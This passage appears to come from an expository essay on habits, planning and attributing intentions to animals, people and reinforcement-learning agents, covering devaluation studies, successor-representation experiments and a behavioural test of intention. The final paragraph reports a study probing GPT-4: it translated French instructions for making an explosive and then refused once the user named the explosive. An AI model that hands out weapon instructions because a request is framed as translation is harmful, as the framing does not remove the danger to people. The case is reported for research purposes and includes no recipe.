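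Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever system gives the less uncertain estimate. Looking ahead makes better use of limited experience, because anything the animal learns about one step immediately affects its estimates for all the earlier ones. But each step of the search adds error. Cached values take longer to learn, since a reward changes the estimates for earlier steps only one step at a time, but the animal can recall them without further calculation. After long training, the brain should therefore rely on the cached value of a lever press.

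The proposal also accounts for two exceptions. Extensively trained rats that could perform either of two actions for two different foods remained sensitive to devaluation. In the model, this is because their experience was spread over more possibilities, which makes cached values less reliable relative to values computed by looking ahead. Entering the food tray also remained sensitive after long training. In the model, this is because it is the last step before eating and so requires less looking ahead. Daw and colleagues concede that the evidence for this second exception is weaker, since the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats. Their simulations reproduced the general pattern of results, but they did not try to fit exact response rates.

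If they are right, an observer can't tell what an animal intends from a single action. A rat might press the same lever and receive the same food on the tenth day and the hundredth, but press it in order to get the food only on the tenth.

### People and changed sequences

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people use something like a visitation table. As in the delivery robot example, such a table should let people adapt to new rewards but not to a new order of events.

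*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task of this kind. Participants first see two sequences of three images, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final images swapped. Finally, they choose between the two opening images, which they have not seen since the swap. Researchers had traditionally taken success after either kind of swap as a sign that a person was using a full model.

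In two behavioural studies, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences. Neither stored values nor a full model, in their simplest forms, would produce that difference. The researchers conclude that people's choices rely partly on stored predictions of future states. They also suggest a subtler notion of habit, in which a person relies on an old expectation about where an action leads but still takes account of what is there now.

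Another possible explanation for the result is that people have a full model but revise its parts at different speeds. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* studies 130 low-risk drinkers on a similar task and simulates an agent that plans with a model, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. With those rates, the delivery robot would switch routes after experiencing each swapped reward once, because it would then value the north route at about 4.5 and the south route at about 7.7. After experiencing the swapped destinations once, it would still give a 70% chance that the bridge led to A, so it would value the routes at about 6.9 and 5.3 and go north. After a second experience, it would narrowly prefer the south. An experimenter who stopped after the first experience would see the pattern expected from an agent with a visitation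 table, even though the robot was planning with a model.

The simulations also include agents with visitation tables, and the study adds a condition in which a previously poor option becomes the best, like the tunnel's side exit. This condition helps because an agent using a visitation table for its old behaviour should fail it, even though only a reward has changed. A later paper, *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, says that much evidence suggests people and animals use visitation tables, but that nobody knows how they acquire them.

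### Whether stored values can amount to an intention

These experiments suggest an objection to attributing any intentions to a Q-learning agent, which resembles the overtrained rat because it acts on stored values. Once its Q-table is finished, the delivery robot will still drive to customer A's house even if the customer has moved away or the parcel is guaranteed to arrive by other means. We can use the definition based on guarantees to work out what a rational agent with the robot's model and rewards would intend, but the robot doesn't use either to choose its actions.

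One reply is that people attribute intentions because doing so is useful. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, study agents whose internal workings are hidden. They warn that explaining such agents can become anthropomorphism, but argue that attributing intentions is practical even if it is not completely correct formally. Their method turns observations of an agent into a graph of simplified states and actions, and measures how well a proposed desire accounts for the agent's behaviour.

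Usefulness is a reasonable standard for attributing an intention, provided that the attribution predicts something that a list of habits would not. If we say that the robot intends to deliver parcels, we predict that it will stay at home when there is nothing to deliver. This prediction may well be correct if the robot has learned values for states that include an empty parcel tray. If it has never encountered a customer who moved away, the prediction will fail, and it would be more accurate to say only that the robot's values came from expected deliveries. Retraining would eventually keep the robot at home, but then the system that responds to the change is the robot together with its training.

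Ward and colleagues turn this standard into a behavioural test. An observer fixes an outcome in the environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the test agrees with their original definition if the agent would respond optimally to every such intervention and changes its policy only when that is strictly better. Under these conditions, the observer doesn't need to know the agent's rewards. The CoinRun agents that ran past misplaced coins fail the test for the coin, because they kept going to the end of the level even with a coin directly in front of them. Agents trained with coins in varied places stopped going to the end once they had a coin, so Ward and colleagues conclude that those agents intended to get it.

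Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, the model recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that the model's original answer was intended to get the user medical attention.

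Another of their cases shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user claimed to already know how to make it, the model refused. By the test, GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence, which named the explosive, may have made the model recognise what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The sentence was meant to fix one outcome and change nothing else, but it is hard to be sure that any sentence given to a language model does that.
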